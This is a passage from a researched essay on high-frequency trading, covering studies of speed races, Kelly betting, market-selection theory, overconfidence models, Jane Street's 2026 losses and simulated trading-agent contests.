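In an earlier draft of the research, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (2014), Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko concluded that the most successful firms owed their performance to taking standing offers and to higher speed. They studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, from August 2010 to August 2012. Firms that took offers in more than 60% of their volume had an average yearly return of 91%, adjusted for common market risks, compared with 23% for firms that took offers in less than 20% of their volume.

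Order type and speed are hard to separate in these results, and neither is a measure of goals. A firm can profit from an outdated offer only if it reaches the offer before its rivals, so fast firms have more reason to take offers. The measure of speed also depended on order type, because it timed how quickly a firm switched from a passive trade to an aggressive one. A firm that seldom takes offers would make few such switches, and their timing may be a poor measure of its equipment's speed. The draft also ranks each firm's speed only against firms with a similar mix of orders, so it never compares an aggressive firm with a passive one of equal speed.

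Forecasting probably contributed as well. When Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko broke down the profits for August 2010 by time scale, the aggressive firms as a group lost money over the first 1,000 or so market trades after a position opened. At the contract's usual pace, that many trades took less than two minutes. The firms more than recovered these losses over periods of up to about three hours. A lead of a few microseconds is unlikely to help much in predicting prices an hour ahead.

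### Races on the London Stock Exchange

An exchange's ordinary records leave out failed attempts, such as an order for an offer that a rival has just taken, or a request to cancel an offer that has just traded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including these failures, for companies in the FTSE 350 index in autumn 2015. The data covered 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021).

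When several firms react to the same public news by trying to take or cancel the same outdated offer, one succeeds and the exchange tells the others that they were too late. Researchers can identify these races from the failed messages. Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average stock of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money within a second. However, races made up 22% of trading volume in these stocks, and the researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

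Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, and the top three alone had 55% of the wins and 66% of the losses. The fastest firms therefore lose often, mostly to one another. Speed lets a firm compete, but chance helps decide which of the fast firms wins. In about 4% of cases, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed their order.

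The top six firms took about 80% of the shares that changed hands in races but supplied only 42% of them, so on balance they picked off slower firms' offers. Four of the six did a disproportionate share of this, while the other two relied on it less and were about as successful in races.

Races are the purest contests of speed in the market, but nearly four-fifths of trading volume took place outside them. Speed helps there too, for example in getting to the front of a queue, but so do forecasts and cheap capital. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the Swedish study doesn't show what share of HFT firms' profits comes from races.

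### Rain on the microwave links

A storm over Ohio can slow a trading firm without changing its programs, staff or aims. American stock index futures trade near Chicago, while funds that track the same indices trade in New Jersey data centres, and news usually affects the futures first. In 2011 and 2012, a small group of firms sent prices between the two places by microwave, about 30% faster than by optical fibre. When heavy rain or snow disrupted the microwaves, the firms' systems automatically switched to fibre.

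Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, identified these periods from the records of 83 weather stations along the route and examined trading in 100 funds. They mainly measured price impact, which is how far the price moves, after a trade, in favour of whoever took the offer. High price impact means that firms with standing offers keep selling just before prices rise and buying just before they fall. During the heaviest precipitation, which lasted 49 minutes on average, price impact fell by about 7%, and spreads and the number of trades also fell. It seems that the firms with microwave links had been trading against outdated offers and could do so less once they lost their speed advantage.

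In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave provider began selling prices from its network to anyone for a small fee, and others soon copied it. After that, storms no longer detectably affected price impact or trading costs, presumably because they slowed all the subscribers alike. Price impact also fell in general, as it had previously done only in bad weather. Both results indicate that differences in speed matter, whatever the absolute speed. Shkilko and Sokolov add in the 2020 journal version that the lasting loss of the speed advantage increased the gains from trade.

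Of all the evidence on speed, this comes closest to an experiment that changes only one trait. But the data do not identify traders, so Shkilko and Sokolov could not measure how much revenue the fast firms lost in a storm. Some firms may also have stopped trading until the weather improved, in which case part of the effect comes from their absence rather than from slower trading.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

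An exchange can also slow traders on purpose with a speed bump, a short delay that it adds to orders. NYSE Amex, an American stock exchange, introduced one in 2017. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) estimated how HFT firms responded. Public data do not identify these firms, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that do, and applied it to all US stocks from 2010 to 2023. After the speed bump, HFT firms' estimated trading against orders others had posted fell by 2.8%, and their estimated trading through their own posted orders fell by 4.6%. After Nasdaq upgraded its data feed in 2011, which made speed more valuable, these measures rose by 0.7% and 1.1% respectively.

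These changes go in the expected direction, but they are small, and most HFT activity evidently did not depend on the features the exchanges altered. A delay that applies equally to everyone also leaves the fastest firm the fastest. Speed bumps therefore help isolate how much trading depends on the reward for speed, but the estimates do not show which firms gained or lost.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more drastic change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then execute them together at a single price. Suppose that an auction takes place every 100 milliseconds and one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another. The lead matters only if news arrives so late in the interval that the faster firm can still respond and the slower one can't:

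10 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 1/10,000

For the other 9,999 of every 10,000 pieces of news, both firms' orders enter the same auction and the better price wins. A batch auction would therefore remove nearly all the value of a small lead in speed, but the algorithms could still compete on their forecasts.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races in this way would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They get this figure by dividing race profits, which were 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value traded outside races, by the average spread investors paid, which was a little over 3 hundredths of a percent. The estimate isolates the part of investors' costs that comes from races, but it is based on trading under the existing rules. Firms would adapt to batch auctions, so a field trial might produce a different result.

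### New evidence from Shenzhen

The Swedish and London data are more than ten years old. Speeds have increased greatly since then, and in February 2025 the leading firms on Eurex were only nanoseconds apart. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that differences in speed still affect trading.

The Shenzhen Stock Exchange sends its order messages through several channels, each carrying different stocks. When the market opens, a surge of orders congests the channels, and some recover sooner than others. Ordinary investors see a snapshot of the order book about every three seconds, so fast traders gain an advantage from the detailed messages only once the delay falls below that. Guo and colleagues used a data feed from October and November 2025 to compare stocks whose messages had become fast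 enough to give this advantage with stocks whose messages were still late.

They looked for orders that exactly matched the best standing offer. In the first hour of trading, the best price changes between one and seven times a second, so a trader with old information will often miss it. Exact matches became more common as soon as the detailed messages arrived on time. The comparison isolates the effect of fresher information, because the traders presumably ran the same programs throughout the morning. Like the rain study, this one measures market activity, not any firm's revenue.

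Chinese market rules also affect how firms use their speed. An investor who buys shares in Shenzhen generally can't sell them until the next day, which makes market making hard. The exchange also pays no rebates on posted orders and watches closely for rapid cancellations. Guo and colleagues argue that these rules lead fast traders there to concentrate on taking offers, whereas the fastest firms in Sweden profited from both taking and posting. Differences in rules might therefore make the same program look aggressive in one country and patient in the other.

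### The cost of speed and its effect on entry

Co-location costs around €14,000 a month in Frankfurt, which is little compared with the other costs of speed. Aquilina and colleagues also list spending on microwave links, undersea cables, trading algorithms built into hardware, exchanges' private data feeds, and property beside exchanges or on their roofs. They consider skilled staff perhaps the most important item. The faster links built between Chicago and New York from 2010 to 2012 probably cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation.

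A firm without direct data feeds from exchanges can't compete in races. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) gives the delay on a direct feed as tens of microseconds. The consolidated public feed for US stocks had a delay of about 1,128 microseconds in 2015–2016, though it has since become faster. The 2015–2016 delay was more than a hundred times the margin that decided the most common races in London.

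Baron and colleagues collected costs from the published accounts of a few HFT firms. At the American firm GETCO, communications and data processing took 4.5% of trading revenue in 2009 and 17.2% in 2012. The share rose partly because revenue fell by 45%, but spending also roughly doubled, from about $43 million to $91 million. Virtu, a competitor, spent a steadier 9% to 10% of revenue between 2011 and 2015. Such costs are large for a newcomer, but established firms can bear them, since the companies in the sample kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue as profit.

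*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two equally fast firms share $100 million of yearly profit, and a faster connection costs $30 million a year.

| | Rival does not upgrade | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not upgrade | Firm earns $50 million | Firm earns nothing |
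| Firm upgrades | Firm earns $70 million | Firm earns $20 million |

Each firm earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does. Both therefore upgrade and earn $20 million each, but they would have earned $50 million each if neither had upgraded.

Newcomers do start at a disadvantage. In the Swedish data, an HFT firm that had started trading a stock within the past month reacted 44 milliseconds more slowly than established firms and earned less. It was also 1.4 percentage points more likely to stop trading the stock on any given day. That 44-millisecond gap is thousands of times longer than a typical race, so these firms were losing by a wide margin.

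Money is probably only part of the barrier to new firms. Baron and colleagues mention trade secrets and contracts that prevent employees from taking their knowledge to a competitor. On the Chicago–New York route, the US communications regulator limited the number of microwave licences, so even a rich firm might have failed to get a link. The barrier also depends on the strategy. In the E-mini market, new firms that mostly took offers did much worse than established ones, but Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found no such handicap among new firms that mostly posted offers. Whether a firm survives a slow start also depends on how much capital it can raise.

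### Speed and aims

None of these researchers measured what the programs or their owners were aiming for. The Swedish firms all trade for their own profit and probably all try to maximize it. If so, no regression could have detected an effect of aims. Storms and delayed messages changed traders' speed, but presumably not their aims. The results therefore show that speed is valuable to firms with their current aims, but not how a firm with a more limited aim and the same connection would do.

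Aims could also affect success by influencing whether a firm buys speed, which would be part of their total effect but not their direct effect. Only about half of the firms that could have bought the 2012 Stockholm upgrade did so immediately. The others may have been satisfied with their earnings, or their strategies may not have required the extra speed. The trading records don't distinguish these explanations.

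The prisoner's dilemma suggests that modest firms will often buy speed too. Suppose one of the two firms in the example needs $15 million a year and wants no more. If its rival doesn't upgrade, the modest firm already earns $50 million and has no reason to upgrade. But if the rival does upgrade, the modest firm must do the same or earn nothing. A maximizer upgrades in either case, so one maximizer is enough to make both firms pay for speed. A fast connection is therefore only weak evidence that a firm is a maximizer.

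## Does capital flow to the most aggressive trader?

When a trader reinvests its profits, how fast its capital grows depends partly on what share it risks on each bet, and it is easy to risk too much.

### How much to stake

Take a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays even money, so that a stake of $1 either gains or loses $1. A trader makes this bet again and again, each time staking the same share f of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, it is easiest to add up their logarithms. The average growth per round, in natural logs, is:

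g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that at even odds this growth rate peaks when f equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. The table follows traders who start with $1:

| Share staked | Log growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
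| 10% | 0.015 | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 30% | 0.015 | $4.37 | $339 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $83 million |

The third column gives a typical result, because the odds predict 60 wins in 100 rounds. The last column averages over every possible sequence of wins and losses, and a few extremely lucky sequences dominate that average. A trader maximizes its expected wealth by staking everything each round. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of having won every time and turned its dollar into $1,024, and otherwise it has nothing. If it continues indefinitely, it goes broke with probability one.

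Kelly also proved that a gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing share will eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed share, and stay ahead. Selection therefore favours an intermediate appetite for risk. A trader that stakes more than about 39% of its capital loses money in the long run, even though the odds favour it on every bet.

A trader that takes too much risk can still be ahead after many rounds. If one trader stakes 20% of its capital and another stakes 40% on the same outcomes, the second has a 38% chance of being ahead after ten rounds, 13% after 100, and less than 0.1% after 1,000. A large group makes it more likely that a high-risk trader leads early on. With 100 traders of each kind, all betting independently, the richest after ten rounds has a 99% chance of being one that stakes 40%. Investors who back the best recent performer will therefore tend to give their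 money to traders that take too much risk.

None of this depends on whether a trader's goal has a limit. The trader that stakes everything and the trader that stakes 20% are both maximizers, one of expected wealth and the other of long-run growth. Kelly uses logarithms because gains compound, and he says they have nothing to do with how the gambler values money. A trader that wants to turn $1 into $10 and then stop can also stake 20%. It would typically need about 114 rounds, and until it reached $10 its capital would grow as fast as the growth maximizer's.

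### Which traders survive in a market

Kelly's gambler faces odds set by someone else, but traders' own orders move market prices, so a strategy's success depends on the strategies around it. Economists have long used this kind of competition to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian, who stressed that a winner only has to beat its rivals. As in a race, he wrote in 1950, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". In 1953, Milton Friedman went further and argued that natural selection helps to validate the assumption of profit maximization.

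Later economists tried to prove such claims for investors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, starts from a 1992 result by Blume and Easley. If all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next results, as Kelly's gambler does, end up with all the wealth. If nobody invests this way, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save and found that among equally patient traders, only those with accurate beliefs survive, if there are any.

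Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. They showed that survival depends entirely on patience and beliefs, which they combined in a survival index. For traders who bet on the same kind of random event in every round, the index is:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − I

The discount factor measures patience. It is the weight a trader gives to consumption in the next round relative to consumption now. I is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. It equals the growth a Kelly bettor would lose by acting on those beliefs. A trader who thinks the 60% bet wins 70% of the time would stake 40%, and its growth would fall from 0.020 to −0.002. Its I is the difference, about 0.023.

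The trader with the highest index survives, and the wealth of any trader with a lower one falls towards zero. Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Ann knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.96, while Bob believes in the 70% chance and has a discount factor of 0.99. Ann's index is ln(0.96) − 0 = −0.041. Bob's is ln(0.99) − 0.023 = −0.033, so Bob eventually owns nearly everything. If both have logarithmic preferences, Ann spends 4% of her wealth each round and Bob spends 1%, and his extra saving outweighs his losses from betting on the wrong odds.

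Risk appetite does not appear in the index, which is surprising after the Kelly example. Blume and Easley explain why. If Bob is certain that the bet wins 70% of the time, he thinks an endless future in which it wins 60% of the time is impossible, so he sells whatever he would have owned in such a future and buys more in the futures he believes in. Ann does the opposite. When the bet turns out to win 60% of the time, Bob has already sold his share of that future. A cautious trader makes smaller trades of this kind, but they still add up over unlimited time. If Bob and Ann were equally patient, Bob would therefore eventually lose everything, whatever his attitude to risk.

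The proof needs strong conditions. Traders must be able to bet on, or insure against, every possible event (economists call such markets complete), and the economy's total output must stay within fixed bounds. Without complete markets, the result can fail. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset so far that rational traders choose to spend more and save less. This response is sensible, but it causes them to gradually lose their share of the wealth.

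Buying better information does not guarantee that a trader will drive out rivals either. In a model by Emanuela Sciubba, described in Blume and Easley's survey, some traders buy information and others do not, and the uninformed traders survive. The same may be true of speed, since slower firms also made money in the Swedish data.

### How long selection takes

In an economy that grows without limit, risk aversion affects which investors survive. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) modelled investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate, and derived a survival index that depends on their patience, their risk aversion and the accuracy of their beliefs. If investors differ only in their beliefs, those with incorrect beliefs cannot survive for ever, but with realistic numbers in the model, selection was "excessively slow". Slight differences in patience or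 risk aversion could also let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market.

In the 60% bet, a trader who believes the chance is 62% has an I of only 0.0008. Its wealth relative to that of an equally patient trader who knows the true chance halves in about 820 rounds. That would take longer than any stock exchange has existed at one round a year, but less than a day for a program that places a thousand such bets daily.

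High-frequency trading might therefore weed out bad forecasts far faster than ordinary investing. But the calculation assumes that a trader can stake a fixed share of its growing wealth on every bet, and many trading opportunities are too small for this. Engineers might also correct a bad forecast before the market weeds it out.

### When overconfidence pays

An investor who takes too little risk can benefit from underestimating it. In the Kelly example, a very cautious trader might stake 5% and grow by 0.009 a round. If it underestimates the danger and stakes 15%, it grows by 0.019. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found a similar effect in a model where some investors misjudge how much returns vary. These investors can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. The probability that they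 come to hold most of the wealth can also be close to one, even though they take excessive risk and spend more.

The model assumes that the mistaken investors do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if such investors dominated a market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might then profit at their expense. This objection is serious for a claim about who ends up owning the market, but less so for a claim about a small group of overconfident traders in a large market, who would barely affect prices.

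Overconfidence can raise a trader's profits for a different reason when the trader does affect prices. *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two well-informed traders competing to profit from what they know. An overconfident trader may earn more than its rational opponent, and more than it would if it were rational, because its opponent expects it to trade heavily and so trades less.

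For example, suppose two traders learn that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit either one buys raises the price for both by $1. If both understand the news correctly, each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4 × ($12 − $8) = $16. If one trader instead believes the asset is worth $15 more, it buys 6 units. Its rational rival anticipates this and buys only 3, since buying more would raise the price enough to reduce its profit. The price rises by $9, so the overconfident trader earns $18 and the rational one earns $9.

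| | Rival is rational | Rival is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is rational | Trader earns $16 | Trader earns $9 |
| Trader is overconfident | Trader earns $18 | Trader earns $10 |

Each trader earns more by being overconfident, whether its rival is overconfident or rational. But two overconfident traders earn $10 each, while two rational traders would earn $16 each. Kyle and Wang find the same prisoner's dilemma between two investment funds for some parameter values in their model. Each fund hires an overconfident manager, and both end up worse off.

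The advantage comes from a believable commitment to trade heavily. A trader with accurate beliefs would do as well if it could commit to buying 6 units and let its rival know. Trading firms keep their code secret, so a rival would have to infer the commitment from past orders. The commitment also doesn't require an unlimited goal, because a program could buy its 6 units, collect $18 and stop for the day.

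Experiments with people give mixed results. For *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen built a laboratory market in which participants received private clues about an asset's value and then traded it. The weaker clues were right 60% of the time, so two that agreed justified a confidence of about 69%, and participants who reported a higher figure counted as overconfident. Overconfidence raised the profits of experienced traders in some settings where everyone knew how good the clues in the market were. It lowered them in the setting that Wang and colleagues consider most realistic, where nobody knew how good the others' clues were. Traders didn't become systematically less overconfident with practice over the 14 paid rounds.

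### Profiting less to hurt a rival more

A trader can be overconfident enough to reduce its own profit and still outlast its rival. Suppose the overconfident trader in the example believes the news is worth $21. It buys 10 units, its rival buys just 1, and the price rises by $11. The overconfident trader earns $10 and its rival earns $1. Compared with the case where both were rational, its profit is $6 lower and its rival's is $15 lower. If each needs $5 a day to cover its expenses, only the overconfident trader stays in business.

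Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls such behaviour spiteful and uses it to show that Friedman's claim about profit maximization is not generally true. A spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it maximized its own profit, but more likely to survive than the competitors it harms. The argument applies only to firms with market power, because a trader too small to move prices cannot hurt anyone by overtrading. The fastest part of the London market, where six firms won 82% of the races, might be concentrated enough for this to matter.

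Of these models, Schaffer's best supports the idea that markets reward aggression. In it, a strict profit maximizer would lose to a firm that cared more about beating its rivals than about its own earnings, so aggression can succeed even when it doesn't maximize profit.

### Elimination and being outgrown

Two traders start with $1 million each and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out its gains to its owner. After 20 years:

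- the first trader has $1 million × 1.1²⁰ = $6.73 million, or about 87% of their joint capital;
- the second still has $1 million, still earns $100,000 a year and has paid its owner $2 million.

The second trader is still in the market and as profitable as ever, but the first has outgrown it. Whether this counts as selection against paying out profits depends on whether one measures by number of traders or by capital. Half of the traders still pay out their profits, but they control only 13% of the capital.

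This difference can be easy to miss in theorems about survival. Blume and Easley's traders vanish in an economy with limited output, where a trader whose share falls to zero has nothing left to live on. In a growing economy, a trader's share can fall towards zero while its income stays level or even rises.

But being outgrown can lead to elimination. If the second trader has fixed costs of $60,000 a year, it makes a profit of $40,000. If the first trader's growing orders use up the best opportunities and push returns down to 5%, the second would earn $50,000 before costs and lose $10,000. Larger rivals can also raise the cost of keeping up because they can spend more on fast connections. A modest trader's survival therefore depends less on its share of the market's capital than on whether its larger rivals compete for the same trades.

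Paying out profits also leaves a firm less able to absorb losses. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms decide how much of their earnings to keep. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its payments to its owners never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because beyond that amount another dollar adds too little safety to justify delaying payment. But a long enough run of losses can exhaust any fixed reserve, so the firm eventually goes bankrupt. Maximizing expected profit therefore does not give a firm the best chance of surviving.

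A firm that will eventually go bankrupt may take a very long time to do so. If one year in ten is bad and three bad years in a row ruin a firm, its chance of failing within a century is less than 9%. Most firms would close for some other reason first.

A firm's payout policy is also a poor guide to its goal. Dutta and Radner's firm pays out money because it is a maximizer. A firm with a limited goal, such as staying in business for as long as possible, might keep every dollar it earns.

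### When more capital doesn't help

Many trading strategies earn less per dollar as they grow, because larger orders push prices further against the trader. Suppose a fund with K billion dollars would earn 40% if its orders had no effect on prices, but loses 2 percentage points for each billion it manages. Its yearly profit in billions is:

profit = 0.40K − 0.02K²

| Capital | Return | Yearly profit |
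|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 30% | $1.5 billion |
| $8 billion | 24% | $1.92 billion |
| $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| $15 billion | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| $20 billion | 0% | nothing |

Beyond $10 billion, additional money reduces the fund's total profit. An owner with other uses for the money should stop adding it sooner. When the fund holds K billion dollars, the next dollar earns 0.40 − 0.04K, which falls to 8% at $8 billion. An owner who can earn 8% elsewhere should keep the fund at that size and take out all further profits.

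Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades using mathematical models, runs its Medallion fund in much this way. It limits the fund's size and pays out the profits, mostly to its own staff. Medallion is one of the most successful funds in history and has survived decades of competition, though any mediocre fund that reinvested its gains would outrank it on growth in capital alone.

Renaissance's Medallion fund shows that a trading program can prosper for decades without taking in ever more capital. It is weaker evidence that traders with limited goals can survive, because a firm trying to make as much money as possible would also cap the fund if its strategies earned lower returns on larger sums. Renaissance has also run separate funds for outside clients, which suggests that its owners still wanted to earn more.

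Limited room also changes how much risk a trader should take. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each time on the bet with the highest expected return. On the 60% bet he would gain $20 on average over 100 weeks, compared with $4 if he staked 20 cents. He cannot go broke, since he gets a new dollar every week. Staking everything is therefore the best policy for a trader that risks a small, fixed sum each time, although it ruins one that reinvests its winnings.

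High-frequency races are closer to the second case. The average race on the London exchange was worth about £2, and a firm with ten times the capital could not make it worth £20. Extra money might buy a faster connection, but a firm that already has the fastest one gains very little from more capital in these races. All the races in stock markets worldwide are worth an estimated $5 billion or so a year, and no firm could earn more than that from them.

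### Jane Street

Jane Street, an American market maker, has grown far past that limit. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) puts its trading revenue for 2025 at $39.6 billion, a Wall Street record and 11% more than its nearest rival, JPMorgan Chase. That is over $11 million for each of its 3,500 employees. The firm took in another $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*, which also notes that it trades its own capital.

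The 2025 figure is nearly eight times the estimated worldwide value of speed races. That estimate is older and covers only stocks, but the gap is too wide for races to explain most of the revenue. Some of the revenue came from rising valuations of Jane Street's stakes in private companies. A firm with large profits and crowded short-term strategies has a clear reason to make such investments, because they can absorb much more money than a race worth £2, but they also expose the firm to much larger losses.

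Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026 (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI companies, and part from shares in Asia. Two people who spoke to Reuters connected the whole loss to the hedge fund (Sen, 2026, *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*). But an internal note cited by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn attributes the losses largely to the same group of trades that had done especially well in the second quarter, which better fits the account that includes both sources.

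Situational Awareness came close to the worst outcomes in the Kelly table. The fund had done very well in the first half of the year, and the value of Jane Street's stake had risen with it. When AI shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more money to cover its loans (a margin call), and it had to sell a large part of its shareholdings to Citadel, a bigger rival. Borrowing makes this kind of trouble much more likely. A fund that invests $100 of its own money and $100 of borrowed money loses all of its own if its shares fall by half, while a fund that invests only its own $100 still has $50. Wallstreetcn reports that some of the chip stocks most exposed to AI fell by about half that month.

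Jane Street could afford its mistake in July. By mid-August its net trading revenue for the year still exceeded $40 billion, so it had made more than $55 billion outside July. A firm with smaller reserves might not have survived a loss of that size. Large reserves let a firm take risks that would ruin a smaller one, and an observer who saw only the survivors could easily attribute their success to boldness when it was due to capital.

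After the loss, Jane Street cut much of its risk in the areas where it had lost money and took less risk in other strategies. Doherty and colleagues quote a partner, Turner Batty, as writing that the firm's positions now seemed appropriate for its "present risk tolerance". The Kelly rule requires a trader to cut back after a loss. A trader that always stakes 20% of its money bets $20 when it has $100 and $16 when it has $80, though it wants more money just as much as before.

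## Do harder optimizers win when speed is held equal?

A simulation can give all trading programs the same connection, data and capital, so that only their trading methods differ. Researchers have run such contests since 1990. The programs range from one that quotes random prices to one that plans for long-run profit, so they differ widely in optimization strength.

### The simulated market

Most of these contests follow an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith first ran with students in the 1950s. Each buyer receives a secret limit price, the most it may pay for one unit, and each seller receives a secret minimum. A trader's profit is the difference between its limit and the price it trades at, so a buyer with a limit of 1.05 that pays 0.99 earns 0.06. Traders periodically receive new units to buy or sell.

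The Bristol Stock Exchange (BSE), a free simulator from the University of Bristol, runs this game with a limit order book. Researchers there have mostly compared six programs:

| Program | How it sets a bid |
|---|---|
| ZIC (Zero Intelligence Constrained) | Picks a random price up to its limit |
| ZIP (Zero Intelligence Plus) | Subtracts a profit margin from its limit, and adjusts the margin after trades and new quotes |
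| AA (Adaptive Aggressive) | Learns a margin too, but also estimates the market's equilibrium price and asks for less when its limit makes a trade hard to get |
| GDX (an extension of a method by Gjerstad and Dickhaut) | Uses dynamic programming, which takes future trades into account, to find the price with the best expected long-run profit |
| SHVR (Shaver) | Beats the best bid by the smallest permitted step |
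| GVWY (Giveaway) | Quotes its limit price, with no attempt at profit |

For about a decade after AA appeared in 2006, researchers generally ranked AA first, then GDX, ZIP and ZIC. Cliff and Rollins (2020), in *Methods Matter*, point out that this ranking came from a few thousand test sessions in a small number of market conditions.

### Equal and measured reaction times

The early simulators gave every program the same number of turns, no matter how long it took to compute. Hanifan and Cartlidge began with this rule, in markets where half the traders ran one program and half ran another. At equal speed, AA earned more than each of its four rivals, GVWY, SHVR, ZIC and ZIP.

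They then slowed AA down by giving its rivals more turns. AA was still ahead of GVWY and ZIP when it was ten times slower than they were, but fell behind by the time it was twenty times slower. It fell behind ZIC when it was between five and ten times slower, and behind SHVR before it was twice as slow.

Hanifan and Cartlidge timed the programs over 52 million calls and found that AA took 9.5 microseconds on average and SHVR 6.9. When they set the number of turns to match the measured times, this difference was enough for SHVR to earn significantly more than AA. For most other pairs, the measured speeds made no significant difference.

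Being faster did not always help. When SHVR competed with GVWY, it earned more by acting later, because GVWY offers the best price it can afford and a later SHVR trader can take advantage of that price. In markets where every trader ran AA, fast buyers did better than slow ones, but slow sellers did better than fast ones. Sellers who waited had a chance to see better bids.

### A simulator that does not pause

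BSE stops the whole market while a program computes, so a program that takes ten seconds to respond does no worse than if it took a millisecond. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) built a second version, TBSE, in which the market keeps moving while programs compute. By the time a slow program has worked out its best price, a faster one may have taken the trade. TBSE still only roughly imitates a real market, because the programs share one processor that switches rapidly between them.

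Cliff and Rollins used both simulators to test all 15 pairs of the six programs. They tried 19 ratios for each pair, from one trader against nineteen to nineteen against one, and ran 1,000 sessions at each ratio. They did all this with a fixed equilibrium price and again with one that moved during the session, which makes 1.14 million sessions in total. A program won a session if its traders earned more on average than the other program's. Adding up each program's wins against its five rivals gives these shares:

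| Program | Market pauses, fixed price | No pauses, fixed price | No pauses, moving price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 64% | 65% | 59% |
| SHVR | 62% | 55% | 46% |
| GDX | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| GVWY | 45% | 56% | 56% |
| ZIC | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| ZIP | 33% | 43% | 63% |

(ZIP's 63% is uncertain. The published win counts show ZIP beating ZIC in 17,025 of 19,000 sessions, but the paper's discussion implies that ZIC won that contest. If so, the last column should show 48% for ZIP and 43% for ZIC.)

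AA stayed at or near the top throughout, so its more elaborate method helped. But the other programs didn't rank by sophistication, even in the first column, where computing time doesn't matter. There, SHVR, which needs fewer than ten core lines of code, did slightly better than GDX, while ZIP, which learns its margins, did slightly worse than ZIC, which sets prices at random.

When the market paused at a fixed price, GDX beat GVWY in 65% of their sessions. Without pauses, GVWY won 59% at a fixed price and 71% at a moving one, so computing time probably explains much of the change. But speed can't explain everything. GDX is about ten times slower than AA, and Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Time Matters*, expected it to do worse than SHVR once speed counted. In TBSE, GDX beat SHVR in 79% of sessions at a fixed price and 86% at a moving one.

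AA also beat SHVR in TBSE, by 56% to 44% at a fixed price, whereas Hanifan and Cartlidge found the opposite at measured speeds. Hanifan and Cartlidge modelled speed by giving faster programs extra turns, while TBSE lets all the programs compute in parallel. AA's defeat by SHVR may therefore depend on the simulator, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Results also depend on which other programs are in the market. In Cliff and Rollins's pairwise tests, AA beat GDX in 60% of sessions when the market paused and the price was fixed. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, used the same pausing simulator but varied the mix of programs more widely. GDX consistently outperformed AA over more than a million sessions. If the best program depends on the mix, a program that spreads through a market may change the conditions that made it successful.

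Counting wins also ignores their size. A program could make a penny in each of nine sessions and lose a pound in the tenth, so its capital would shrink even though it won 90% of the time.

### How Giveaway makes money

GVWY can earn a profit even though it offers to trade at exactly its limit, because a bid above the best ask trades at the ask's price. For example, a GVWY buyer with a limit of 1.05 earns 0.06 when the best ask is 0.99.

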